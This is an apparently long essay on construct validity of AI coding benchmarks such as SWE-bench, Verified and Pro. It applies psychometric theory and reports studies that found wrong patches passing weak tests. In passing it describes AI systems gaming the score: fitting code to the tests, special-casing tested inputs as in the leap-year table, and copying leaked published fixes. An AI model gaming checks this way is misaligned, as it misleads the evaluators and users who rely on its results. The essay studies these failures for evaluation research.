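# Construct validity of AI benchmarks: when a coding score reflects the test problems and when it reflects skill

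## How does a coding benchmark turn a model's work into a score?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems for comparing AI systems. Each system writes code for every problem, a program runs tests on that code, and the score is the percentage of problems on which the tests pass. People then read the score as a measure of programming skill, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers who study tests call an unobservable attribute like this a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct.

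A system can pass a coding benchmark by writing good code, but it can also pass by fitting its code to the tests, remembering a published answer from its training data or looking the answer up. The score is the same in each case, which makes it hard to show that the score reflects skill. Finding where these problems arise requires knowing how a bug report leads to a score. SWE-bench (SWE stands for software engineering) is the obvious benchmark to examine because it and its successors have become the usual way to measure coding ability.

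### One problem from start to finish

SWE-bench problems come from GitHub, a website that hosts the code of many open-source projects. Users of these projects report bugs by filing what GitHub calls issues. A contributor writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, which the maintainers merge into the project if they accept it. Careful contributors also add tests, so the history of a well-run project contains the bug report, the code before the fix, a human-written fix and tests that can check other fixes.

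To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after applying the human fix, and kept the 2,294 problems in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

One SWE-bench problem comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation pages for software. A user reported that Sphinx formatted a section called "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on, and included examples that reproduced the error. The system being tested gets the text of the report and the codebase from before the fix. The codebase for an average SWE-bench problem has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests. The system must return a patch, a list of lines to delete and add.

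Jimenez and colleagues gave their own model, SWE-Llama, the Sphinx problem along with the contents of the files that needed changing, so it didn't have to find them. The model changed the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. The reference patch, the human fix supplied with the problem, checks the setting first.

Two groups of tests determine whether a patch is good enough. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human-written reference patch is applied, so they check whether the bug is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the reference patch, so they check whether a new patch breaks something else. Every SWE-bench problem has at least one fail-to-pass test, and a median of 51 further tests check that existing functions still work. The system does not see any of these tests while it works.

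For the Sphinx problem, one test generated documentation with the setting off and compared the result with the correct page. SWE-Llama's patch failed this test, so the problem counted as unsolved. The model had found the right function but got no credit for it, because a patch must pass every test in both groups to count. If the tests had covered only the setting that the user complained about, the same faulty patch would probably have passed.

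The headline score, or pass rate, is the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the web page for a later benchmark in the SWE-bench family, calls this figure the "resolve rate". The system usually gets one try at each problem. All problems carry equal weight, although some are much smaller than others. A revised version of Deng, Da and colleagues' 2025 paper *SWE-Bench Pro* counts 161 problems in the 500-problem SWE-bench Verified that require changing only one or two lines. The number of problems scored can also vary. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation's page of its own test results, gives scores on 484 of the 500 problems, the ones it could validate on its own machines.

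### The model is only part of what gets the score

SWE-Llama received its text in one go and replied with a patch. Today's systems mostly work as agents. An agent is a language model running in a loop: it issues a command to search the code, edit a file or run a program, reads the result and picks its next command, until it submits a patch. The software around it, the harness, supplies the problem and the tools and afterwards runs the tests. (Many researchers call the part that supplies the tools a scaffold.)

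The choice of harness can change a model's score a great deal. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's scores on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-problem subset, ranged from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with a better one. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) concluded that the harness mattered as much as the model.

That may be less true now. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three harnesses each. Scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by less than two percentage points for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but by 7.5 points for Inkling, a weaker model. However, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved more than 95% of the problems, which leaves little room for a harness to help. Dan and colleagues therefore report scores for a "system", meaning a model together with its harness and reasoning effort setting.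 Similarly, the official SWE-bench site's main ranking for Verified compares whole systems of any design, while a separate "Bash Only" view is for comparing language models.

### The SWE-bench family

The original SWE-bench was very hard for the models of 2023, partly because, as OpenAI found, it included problems that a system could hardly solve from the information it received. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to remove such problems. It hired 93 developers to review 1,699 of the original problems, with three reviewing each one. It dropped any problem in which at least one reviewer flagged a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them, and took 500 from the rest. With only the problems changed, GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on Verified.

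Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025 as a harder successor to SWE-bench. Its reference patches change an average of 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines across 1.7 files in SWE-bench. It has 1,865 problems: 731 are public, 276 come from the private code of startups, and 858 are withheld so that Scale AI can later check whether systems have overfitted to the public set.

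On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting Verified scores, citing faulty tests and leaked answers. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July, OpenAI retracted that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of Pro's problems were broken. It named no replacement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

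By then the best score on Pro's public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but that rise may not all reflect progress in the models. The 23.3% was GPT-5's score at launch, and the revised paper by Deng and colleagues reports 41.8% for GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, on the same 731 problems. Presumably a change in how they ran the evaluation accounts for most of the difference.

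In October 2026, Dan and colleagues from Scale AI and the AI developer Reflection AI published SWE-Bench Pro V2, a repaired version of the public set. It keeps 642 of the 731 problems and labels 51 of them "Hard". SWE-Bench Pro Verified is a separate repair by other researchers. The table gives the best score published with each benchmark and a later high score where there is one.

| Benchmark | Released | Problems | Best score at release | Later high | Source |
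|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 2,294 | 1.96% | 20% (August 2024) | Jimenez and colleagues; OpenAI |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 500 | 33.2% | 80.9% (February 2026) | OpenAI; OpenAI |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public set | September 2025 | 731 | 23.3% | 80.3% (eight months on) | Deng and colleagues; OpenAI |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | October 2026 | 642 | 99.4% | | Dan and colleagues |

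Newer benchmarks have begun to drop parts of the SWE-bench method. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a benchmark from November, Pigott (2026) had practising engineers write 100 change requests for real codebases instead of taking tasks from old pull requests. The grading gives partial credit, although some faults still cause a patch to fail completely. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3%. Comparing that score with the 99.4% in the table doesn't support any conclusion about the models, because Pigott chose the final tasks for their difficulty and the two percentages measure different things.

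### From tests passed to programming skill

Suppose a company announces that its new agent scores 80% on one of these benchmarks. A reader who takes this to mean that the agent is good at programming has accepted a chain of four claims:

1. The agent's patches passed the tests on 80% of the problems.
2. So the agent solved those problems.
3. So it can solve problems of this kind, including ones that aren't in the benchmark.
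4. So it has programming skill.

Only the claim about the tests is something anybody observed. The others are inferences, and each needs support of its own.

Passing the tests shows that a model solved the problem only if the tests are good. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that if the fail-to-pass tests pass, "this means the edit solves the issue". As Dan and colleagues explain, that is true only if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. Jimenez and colleagues had already warned in the original paper that running tests isn't enough to guarantee that a model's code will perform reliably.

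Even if an agent really fixed the bugs in a benchmark, concluding that it can fix similar ones assumes that its method would work on new problems. It would if the agent wrote each fix from an understanding of the code rather than from memory. The conclusion also depends on which problems count as similar. Brand and Denain found that nearly half the problems in SWE-bench Verified come from one project, the web framework Django, and over 80% come from five projects. Bug fixes make up 87% of the problems, and an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the problems in under an hour. In the revised SWE-bench Pro paper, GPT-5's score falls from 41.8% on public code to 15.7% on the private code of startups. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of business codebases, but models may also know the public projects better, and the two scores aren't enough to tell which explanation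 is right.

The most ambitious claim is that a coding score reflects programming skill in general. Programmers also design systems and work out what vague requests mean, and SWE-bench Verified tests almost none of that. Brand and Denain drew a narrower conclusion. They thought a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that a model could fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects by itself. That would be useful, but it's much less than people usually infer from a headline.

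### Who relies on the claim about skill

Developers of AI systems rely on coding benchmarks to show that a new product is better than the last one. In *What's in a Benchmark?*, Martinez and Franch (2026) traced 74 of the 133 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of September 2025 to companies. Developers can keep using a benchmark even after it loses an endorsement. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the August report on a new AI model for scientific work, includes an evaluation on SWE-Bench Pro, a month after OpenAI stopped recommending that benchmark. The report also uses SWE-bench Multilingual, an offshoot with 300 problems in nine programming languages.

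Outside benchmark scores have become a routine part of how buyers choose a model, according to a survey of 100 chief information officers cited in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026). But in *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, engineers at the data company Snowflake write that public benchmarks help them follow the market but can't show them which agent works best on their own code, so they built a private benchmark from 65 of their merged pull requests. Snowflake also develops its own coding agent, so it is not a disinterested customer.

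Coding scores can also inform decisions about safety. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for tracking catastrophic risks from its models. In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several evaluations of whether a model had reached the framework's "Medium" risk level for autonomy, reasoning that a model that can do software engineering unaided can do more on its own generally. When it abandoned Pro in 2026, OpenAI said evaluation results still inform its decisions about deployment and safety.

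Buyers mostly need to worry about a score that is too high, because the tool will disappoint them, but a score that is too low is the worse mistake when judging whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI had this concern in 2024, when it found that unsolvable problems were making models look less capable than they were.

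## What is construct validity, and what would a coding score need to have it?

Nobody can tell whether a coding score is too high or too low without other evidence of the system's skill. Psychologists had the same problem measuring intelligence and anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the standard account of how to deal with it.

### A network of evidence

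A test is easy to check when people agree on a criterion, which is an outside measure of what they care about. For example, an employer who wants to predict workers' output can compare their test scores with their output a year later. A construct has no criterion that everyone accepts, and the possible criteria often need checking themselves. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of a test for "compulsive rigidity" that researchers check against psychiatrists' ratings. The ratings may be no better than the test, since they depend on what a psychiatrist happened to notice about the patient. Senior engineers' ratings of an AI agent would have the same weakness.

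Cronbach and Meehl proposed using many imperfect measures together. A construct gets its meaning from a theory, however rough, about how it relates to other constructs and to observable things. They called these relations a nomological network. The theory predicts how scores should behave if a test measures the construct, and researchers can check those predictions.

Their invented example is a test that may measure proneness to anxiety. Students' scores correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.) The test might measure anxiety or how much students care about academic success. Further studies find that the scores correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety questionnaire (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims.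 The near-zero correlations make it fairly safe to drop the idea that the test measures how much students care about academic success.

By the same reasoning, if a coding score reflects skill, systems with high scores should also be good at fixing bugs that users reported after the systems' training ended. They should do about as well when somebody rewords the bug reports, and their scores shouldn't depend much on how famous a project is. A failed prediction counts against the claim, but the fault could lie in the benchmark, the other measure or the idea of skill behind both.

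Training a model on problems that resemble the benchmark makes its score harder to judge. Cronbach and Meehl discussed the human equivalent, coaching. A test that responds to coaching is still a good measure of intellectual functioning if the coaching also improves pupils' schoolwork, but a poor one if it improves only their test-taking. By that standard, a model trained on thousands of Python bug fixes can still have a valid SWE-bench score, provided it also got better at fixing bugs elsewhere.

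Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to state how valid a test is, not just declare it valid, and showed how to set rough limits. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a supposed test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 36%. The true share is then between 36% and 84%. This calculation would be hard to repeat for coding benchmarks because skill and memory probably don't vary independently among language models, since larger models tend to remember more code and also write better code.

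### Messick's two threats

The psychologist Samuel Messick later divided the threats to validity into two kinds. In construct underrepresentation, a test leaves out important parts of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than the construct consistently affects the scores.

SWE-bench Verified underrepresents programming skill because it hardly tests design. A benchmark can also underrepresent a kind of problem that it does include, because of how its developers select the examples. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI benchmarks, gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's results on them wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers. For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues kept a pull request only if it also changed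 the project's tests, so the benchmark presumably has too few changes that are hard to test automatically, such as making an error message clearer.

Irrelevant variance can lower a score or raise it, which Messick called irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness. An example of irrelevant difficulty is a system that finds the right fix but fails because of a formatting mistake in its patch, which has little to do with programming. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks in their review require particular output formats, which can themselves be difficult for models. They recommend testing a model's formatting separately and letting it retry. An example of irrelevant easiness is a system that passes because the published fix was in its training data.

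What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Someone comparing language models should treat a good harness as irrelevant variance, because it raises the score without any change in the model, but for someone choosing a complete product, the harness is part of what the score should measure. Similarly, a programmer who looks up an existing fix at work has probably helped the employer, but the same search invalidates a test of whether an agent can write the fix itself.

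### Validating a claim instead of a test

If the same score can be good evidence for one purpose and bad evidence for another, it makes little sense to ask whether SWE-bench is valid in general. Michael Kane, a researcher in educational measurement, built his approach to validation on this point. He validates a proposed interpretation and use of the scores. Whoever proposes it writes down each inference that leads from the test performance to the conclusion, then looks for evidence for each, especially the doubtful ones.

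The chain of inferences from tests passed to programming skill closely fits Kane's scheme. He calls the usual inferences scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Buyers and safety teams add the decision at the end.

| Inference from a coding score | Kane's term | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The patches passed, so the agent solved these problems | Scoring | The tests accept correct patches and reject wrong ones |
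| So it can solve other problems of this kind | Generalisation | The agent does about as well on new problems of the same kind |
| So it has programming skill | Extrapolation | The agent also does well at work that the benchmark leaves out |
| So a company should buy, release or restrict it | Decision | The likely harm from a wrong score is acceptable |

Evidence for one inference can't make up for a failure at another. Even if a benchmark's problems perfectly represented every kind of programming work, its scores would support no conclusion about skill if its tests accepted broken code. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) goes further and treats the losses as multiplying. If an evaluation loses 30% of its "valid signal" at one stage, 20% at the next and 25% at the last, at most 42% remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban presents the formula as a heuristic, and it can't be more than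 that because valid signal has no common unit. But several modest weaknesses can still add up to a serious one.

Kane's approach also explains why interpreting a low score requires its own argument. A safety team that reads a low score as a sign that a model can't do much harm assumes that the model had suitable tools and that the tests accepted its correct patches. A buyer who rejects the model because of that score can assume much less, only that another product would work better.

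### Does skill have to cause the score?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden rejected most of this in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Validity is therefore a fact about the test, whatever anyone believes about it, just as a thermometer can respond to temperature even if nobody has checked that it does.

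Messick defined validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions that people base on scores. Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, argues that this confuses validity with validation. Validity is a property of a test, and validation is the activity of finding out whether the test has it. The judgement Messick describes is a result of validation.

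The difference matters when an agent passes a problem by copying the published fix. Researchers who rely on a network of correlations will notice the copying only if it makes some prediction fail. It might not, because the models that remember the most fixes may also be the best programmers, and then scores that depend heavily on memory would still correlate well with other measures of skill. Borsboom and colleagues wouldn't accept that correlation as proof of validity. They want validation research to study the processes by which the attribute affects the scores. An agent that copies the fix passes without using its skill at writing fixes, and researchers can discover this by examining how it arrived at its patch. Cronbach and Meehl had also recommended studying how people work through a test, but as one method among several.

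The causal theory sets a looser standard for a whole benchmark than for a single pass. Borsboom holds that validity isn't a matter of degree, and that whether a test measures an attribute is a separate question from how well it does so. Suppose system A fixes 300 of 500 problems by its own work and copies the answers to another 100, which gives it 80%. System B fixes 350 and copies none, which gives it 70%. Skill still affects both scores, so the benchmark counts as valid even though it ranks the weaker programmer first. Anyone choosing between these systems needs to know how much of each score comes from copying. Messick's idea of irrelevant variance is therefore more useful for judging a whole score, though the causal theory is the better guide to a single pass.

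### Four kinds of evidence, and what repetition can't show

Whichever theory they prefer, researchers mostly collect the same kinds of evidence:

- Content evidence shows that the problems cover the full range of work that the construct includes.
- Criterion evidence shows that scores agree with an accepted outside measure, either at the time or later, such as the share of an agent's patches that maintainers merge.
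- Convergent evidence shows that scores rise and fall with other measures of the same construct.
- Discriminant evidence shows that scores don't follow measures of something else, such as how much of a project's code a model can recite.

Convergent evidence is weak on its own, because two coding benchmarks whose answers have both leaked would also agree with each other.

Construct validity differs from reliability, which is the consistency of a measurement when it is repeated. Automatic tests are very reliable in one respect, since the same patch will nearly always get the same verdict. But tests too weak to catch SWE-Llama's faulty Sphinx patch would miss it every time. Caban cites a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents, which found that agents that did nothing passed 38% of one benchmark's airline booking tasks. Those agents would presumably pass the same tasks if tested again.

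Error bars have the same limitation. If a system solves a proportion *p* of *n* problems, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 80% on 500 problems, that is 1.8 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about 3.5 points either way. This formula assumes that the problems are independent draws from a larger pool. Many of the problems in SWE-bench Verified come from Django, so the real uncertainty about Python projects in general is probably greater. The interval still helps keep people from making too much of a one-point lead. But it only accounts for chance in which problems ended up in the benchmark, so it would be just as narrow if 50 of the passes came from copied answers.

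### How much evidence do benchmark developers offer?

Bean and colleagues studied how often papers that introduce benchmarks address these questions. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a language model, screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445. One reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, a second converted the answers into standard categories, and the first checked the conversion.

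According to the reviewers, 78.2% of the papers defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning the term had several competing definitions or no clear one, so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely agreed definition. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the papers, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The standard for validity evidence was generous. The reviewers asked whether the developers had directly addressed their benchmark's validity, and an argument that the tasks were realistic could be enough.

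These percentages are less reliable than they look, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. Two reviewers independently read each of 46 papers, and Bean and colleagues measured their agreement with the Brennan–Prediger kappa, (*P* − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*), where *P* is the proportion of papers on which the reviewers agreed and *k* is the number of possible answers. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected if reviewers chose answers at random, and 1 is perfect agreement. The average over 30 questions was 0.524.

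Agreement was much worse on the questions behind the headline figures. Kappa was 0.317 for whether a definition was contested and 0.305 for whether the developers gave evidence of validity. On whether a paper defined its subject, the reviewers agreed only 53.7% of the time (kappa 0.073). Two people who each answered "yes" at random for 78.2% of papers would have agreed about 66% of the time, so the 78.2% figure deserves very little weight. Counting papers that report statistical tests should take less judgement, although Bean and colleagues give no agreement figure for that question.

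Only 5.7% of the benchmarks in the review, or about 25 papers, tested code generation. The review also stops at 2024 and covers only conference papers, so it would have missed SWE-Bench Pro and OpenAI's announcement of SWE-bench Verified.

A benchmark can measure the right thing even if its developers never showed that it does, and we can't tell from the review how many do. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) therefore goes too far when it cites the review to support its view that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". AI research isn't unusually careless, either. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

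### What if programming skill isn't one thing?

A benchmark developer could object that these requirements are too strict, because programming is a mixture of activities and a system may be good at debugging but bad at design. If programming skill is not a single attribute, no score can be a valid measure of it. Borsboom and colleagues would have to agree, since their theory holds that nobody can measure an attribute that doesn't exist. A coding score could then simply summarize how a system did on a set of tasks. Cronbach and Meehl's view allows this, because they thought construct validation was necessary only when no defined set of tasks captures what the tester wants to measure.

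Researchers can test the factual part of this objection. Factor analysis, a statistical method, can show whether one underlying dimension explains which problems each system passes. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that the professional standards for educational and psychological testing call for this kind of evidence when people read a single total as a measure of ability. The analysis requires each system's result on every problem, and evaluators often release only totals. Finding a single dimension also wouldn't prove that it was skill, because a similar pattern could appear if some models had seen far more of the benchmark's projects in training than others.

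The bigger problem with the modest reading is that hardly anyone sticks to it. Human programmers had already fixed every bug in SWE-bench before the benchmark existed, so nobody needs an AI system to fix them. People care about the score as evidence of how a system would do on other work. Cronbach and Meehl made the same point about counsellors, who have to rely on general constructs because they must predict how people will behave in situations that no study has covered. OpenAI treated the score as much more than a summary of 500 bug fixes when it used SWE-bench to help judge whether a model was dangerously autonomous.

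A narrower construct would be easier to defend. Branford and Kraft describe a method from Wallach and colleagues that starts with the "background concept", the various things people mean by a term. Researchers then choose one explicit definition for a stated purpose, the "systematised concept", and design and check the benchmark against it. For SWE-bench Verified, the definition could be the ability to fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects, which is what Brand and Denain thought a near-perfect score would show. This definition doesn't require all programming to depend on a single attribute. It still covers bugs outside the benchmark, so a pass that came from a copied answer wouldn't be evidence of that ability.

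## What do a pass and a fail prove?

Even a modest claim about fixing Python bugs depends on the tests classifying each patch correctly. Tests can pass a wrong or incomplete patch, which is a false acceptance, or fail a correct one, which is a false rejection.

In principle, a fail is stronger evidence than a pass. If a test is right about what the code should do, one failure proves the code is wrong. A pass proves only that the code behaved correctly in the situations tested.

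### Scenario coverage

A scenario is one situation in which the code must behave correctly, such as a particular input, a state of the program or a way of using it. Scenario coverage is the extent to which the tests exercise the scenarios that the task implies. Programmers more often measure line coverage, the share of lines of code that run during the tests, because a tool can calculate it, whereas no tool can list every scenario that a bug report implies.

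A set of tests can have high line coverage but very low scenario coverage. Suppose the task is to write a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. The benchmark tests 2000, 2023 and 2024, and three systems pass. One uses the correct rule, another checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, and the third looks the year up in a table that lists only 2000 and 2024.

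| Year | Leap year? | Correct rule | "Divisible by 4" | Table of 2000 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 (tested) | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2023 (tested) | No | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2024 (tested) | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1900 (untested) | No | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 2028 (untested) | Yes | Pass | Pass | Fail |

All three answers pass the benchmark. Each fits on one line of code, so running a single test gives 100% line coverage.

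Adding tests helps only if they catch errors the existing tests miss. Testing 1900 exposes the "divisible by 4" rule but not the table, which correctly omits that year. The table fails on 2028, which the rule gets right. The table is an example of special-casing, which a system may do deliberately. These three tests can't distinguish it from an honest mistake or from the correct rule.

### How many tests would be enough?

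Suppose code is wrong in a share *q* of all scenarios, and the tester picks scenarios at random. Each test has a 1 − *q* chance of missing the fault, so the code passes *n* tests with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. Code that is wrong in 5% of scenarios passes 10 tests about 60% of the time and 60 tests about 5% of the time.

Random testing catches bad code much more easily than nearly correct code. Between 2000 and 2399 there are 97 leap years, and the table misses 95 of them. It is wrong for almost 24% of the years, so it has about a 7% chance of passing 10 random tests. The "divisible by 4" rule is wrong for three years (2100, 2200 and 2300), or 0.75%. It would pass 60 random tests about 64% of the time, and it takes 398 tests to bring that below 5%.

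The formula also gives an upper limit on how often code that passes every test is wrong. When code passes a fairly large number *n* of random tests, a tester can say with 95% confidence that it is wrong in no more than about 3/*n* of scenarios. With only three tests the exact limit is 63%, so code that passes all three could still fail most of the time.

All this assumes that the tester draws from the full range of scenarios. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give the example of ReLU, a function common in neural networks that returns zero for any negative number and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Code that always returns zero would pass a million tests on random negative numbers. KernelBench is a benchmark that asks agents to write fast, low-level functions. Zhu and colleagues found that its incomplete random testing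 had overstated the share of correct functions by 31 percentage points.

Contributors wrote the fail-to-pass tests in SWE-bench to check the particular fixes they were working on, as OpenAI and others have pointed out. Contributors naturally test the situation in the bug report and any special cases they thought of while writing the fix, so the tests aren't a random sample. An AI system reads the same bug report, so the situations the tests cover are the ones it is most likely to get right. That makes a pass weaker evidence than the number of tests suggests. The dozens of tests for existing functions do little to strengthen that evidence, because they passed before anybody had fixed the bug.

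Human testers can also do far better than chance. One deliberate test of the year 1900 catches a mistake that tests of hundreds of random years might miss. However, somebody has to think of testing 1900, and a benchmark developer can't tell from the number of tests whether anybody did.

### Wrong patches that pass

Researchers in automated program repair found this problem before language models could write useful code. Early repair systems generated many possible changes to a faulty program and accepted those that passed its tests. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the reported patches of three such systems, GenProg, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They called a patch plausible if it produced correct outputs for every input in the test suite, a weaker standard than correctness. The overwhelming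 majority of the patches weren't correct. Most weren't even plausible, and had been accepted because of errors in the evaluation software.

Qi and colleagues found that most of the accepted patches were each equivalent to a single change that deleted functionality. Deleting a faulty feature stops it from crashing, and the tests will pass if none of them checks that the feature still works. In the same year, Smith and colleagues used "overfitting" to describe patches that pass the available tests but are incorrect. Statisticians use the term for a model that fits its data too closely to predict new data well.

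Benchmarks for language models had the same problem. EvalPlus, a 2023 project by Liu and colleagues, showed that the tests in HumanEval, a popular benchmark of short functions, were insufficient. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that EvalPlus used 80 times as many tests as HumanEval. EvalPlus generated new inputs by altering old ones, for example by removing or repeating an item in a list. This is hard for SWE-bench, where a fix may affect several files and a test may need other parts of the project to run.

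A SWE-bench problem from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, shows how a wrong patch can pass its tests. Seaborn's PolyFit function fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values, and the issue required it to handle missing data. The project's test uses data with values missing from both *x* and *y*. IBM's SWE-1.0 agent submitted a patch that removes the missing values from each variable separately and reports an error if *x* and *y* have different numbers of values left. The numbers were equal in the test, so the patch passed.

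If only *x* has missing values, *x* and *y* are left with different numbers of values, and the user gets an error message instead of a curve. The reference patch handles this case properly. The tests also don't cover the case where *x* is missing its third value and *y* its seventh. The numbers of values then match again, and IBM's patch would presumably fit a curve to mismatched pairs without any warning, which may be worse than an error.

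The benchmark's developers wouldn't have discovered this problem by measuring line coverage on the reference patch. The original test never runs the line that reports the error, but that line exists only in IBM's patch. The test could still run every line of the reference patch.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found the PolyFit case with an automatic search for weak tests. GPT-4o read the issue, the existing tests and the codebase, chose where new tests should go and wrote many versions of them. UTBoost then ran the new tests on the reference patch and on patches by AI agents that had already passed the original tests. Whenever an agent's patch behaved differently from the reference patch, two of the researchers read the patches and tests to decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

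Researchers found insufficient tests for 26 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those problems, and stronger tests showed that 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. Most of the patches still passed, which is a reason not to treat the share of problems with weak tests as the share of passes that are false.

The paper's headline figure, 345 wrong patches across SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, also includes some that passed because the harness misread many entries in the text log of test results. For one Django test whose entry ran over two lines, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. Yu and colleagues found 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified that had passed because of such faults, although the tests themselves may have been fine. Qi and colleagues had found evaluation software accepting bad patches ten years earlier.

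The corrections didn't change the top scores much. Amazon's coding agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying it with its nearest rival. But UTBoost could find a weakness only if an agent had already submitted a patch that exposed it and GPT-4o generated the right test.

### What stronger tests reject

SWE-ABS, which shares its first author with UTBoost, searches more aggressively for wrong patches. It looks for two kinds of gap in the tests. A coverage gap is patch-affected code that the tests never run. A semantic blind spot is wrong behaviour that the tests miss even though they run the code responsible, because they either omit the scenario that would reveal it or check the result too loosely.

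GPT-5 writes new tests to close coverage gaps and loosens any that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. Program slicing then finds the lines of code that influence the changed lines or depend on them. GPT-5 writes further tests for any of those lines that haven't run yet.

To find semantic blind spots in the tests, GPT-5 writes up to two subtly wrong patches for each problem that still pass the original tests, then writes new tests to catch them. Three language models vote on whether each patch is wrong. On a sample of 100, their verdicts agreed with human judgement 98% of the time.

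One of these deliberately wrong patches is for Astropy, an astronomy library. Astropy reads a type of data file in which "NO" marks a missing value, and the issue was a request to make it ignore capitalization in these files. The project's tests use only the spellings "NO" and "no". The wrong patch checks for only those two, so it passes, but it would reject a file containing "No". Like the leap-year table, it handles the tested inputs without implementing the general rule.

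Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. All the patches had passed the original tests, but 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new ones. At least one patch failed on 251 of the 500 problems. The average score dropped by 14.6 percentage points, and the leading agent's fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47% of the failures to faulty logic. Another 35% of the patches handled the main case but missed less common ones.

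The results also support distinguishing scenario coverage from line coverage. GPT-5's initial tests caught wrong patches on 190 problems. Adding tests for lines that hadn't run raised that only to 198, whereas adding tests based on deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. The first gain may have been small partly because the initial tests already ran most of the relevant lines. But the result agrees with older research, including Inozemtseva and Holmes's 2014 study, *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*.

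The 19.8% figure probably overestimates the share of wrong patches somewhat. Strengthened tests can be too strict, and when Yu and colleagues inspected theirs, they found that tests for 53 problems depended on details of the reference patch. They corrected those tests by hand. If we leave out those 53 problems, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%. Even this lower figure could be too high if the researchers missed other tests that were too strict.

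Some of the rejected patches are also wrong only if the task is read strictly. One Django issue asked for a change in how the framework passes a database password to another program. The reference patch first converts the password to text, which the other program requires. The project's test uses the password "secret", and 25 patches without the conversion passed it. They failed a new test with a non-text password, such as a number.

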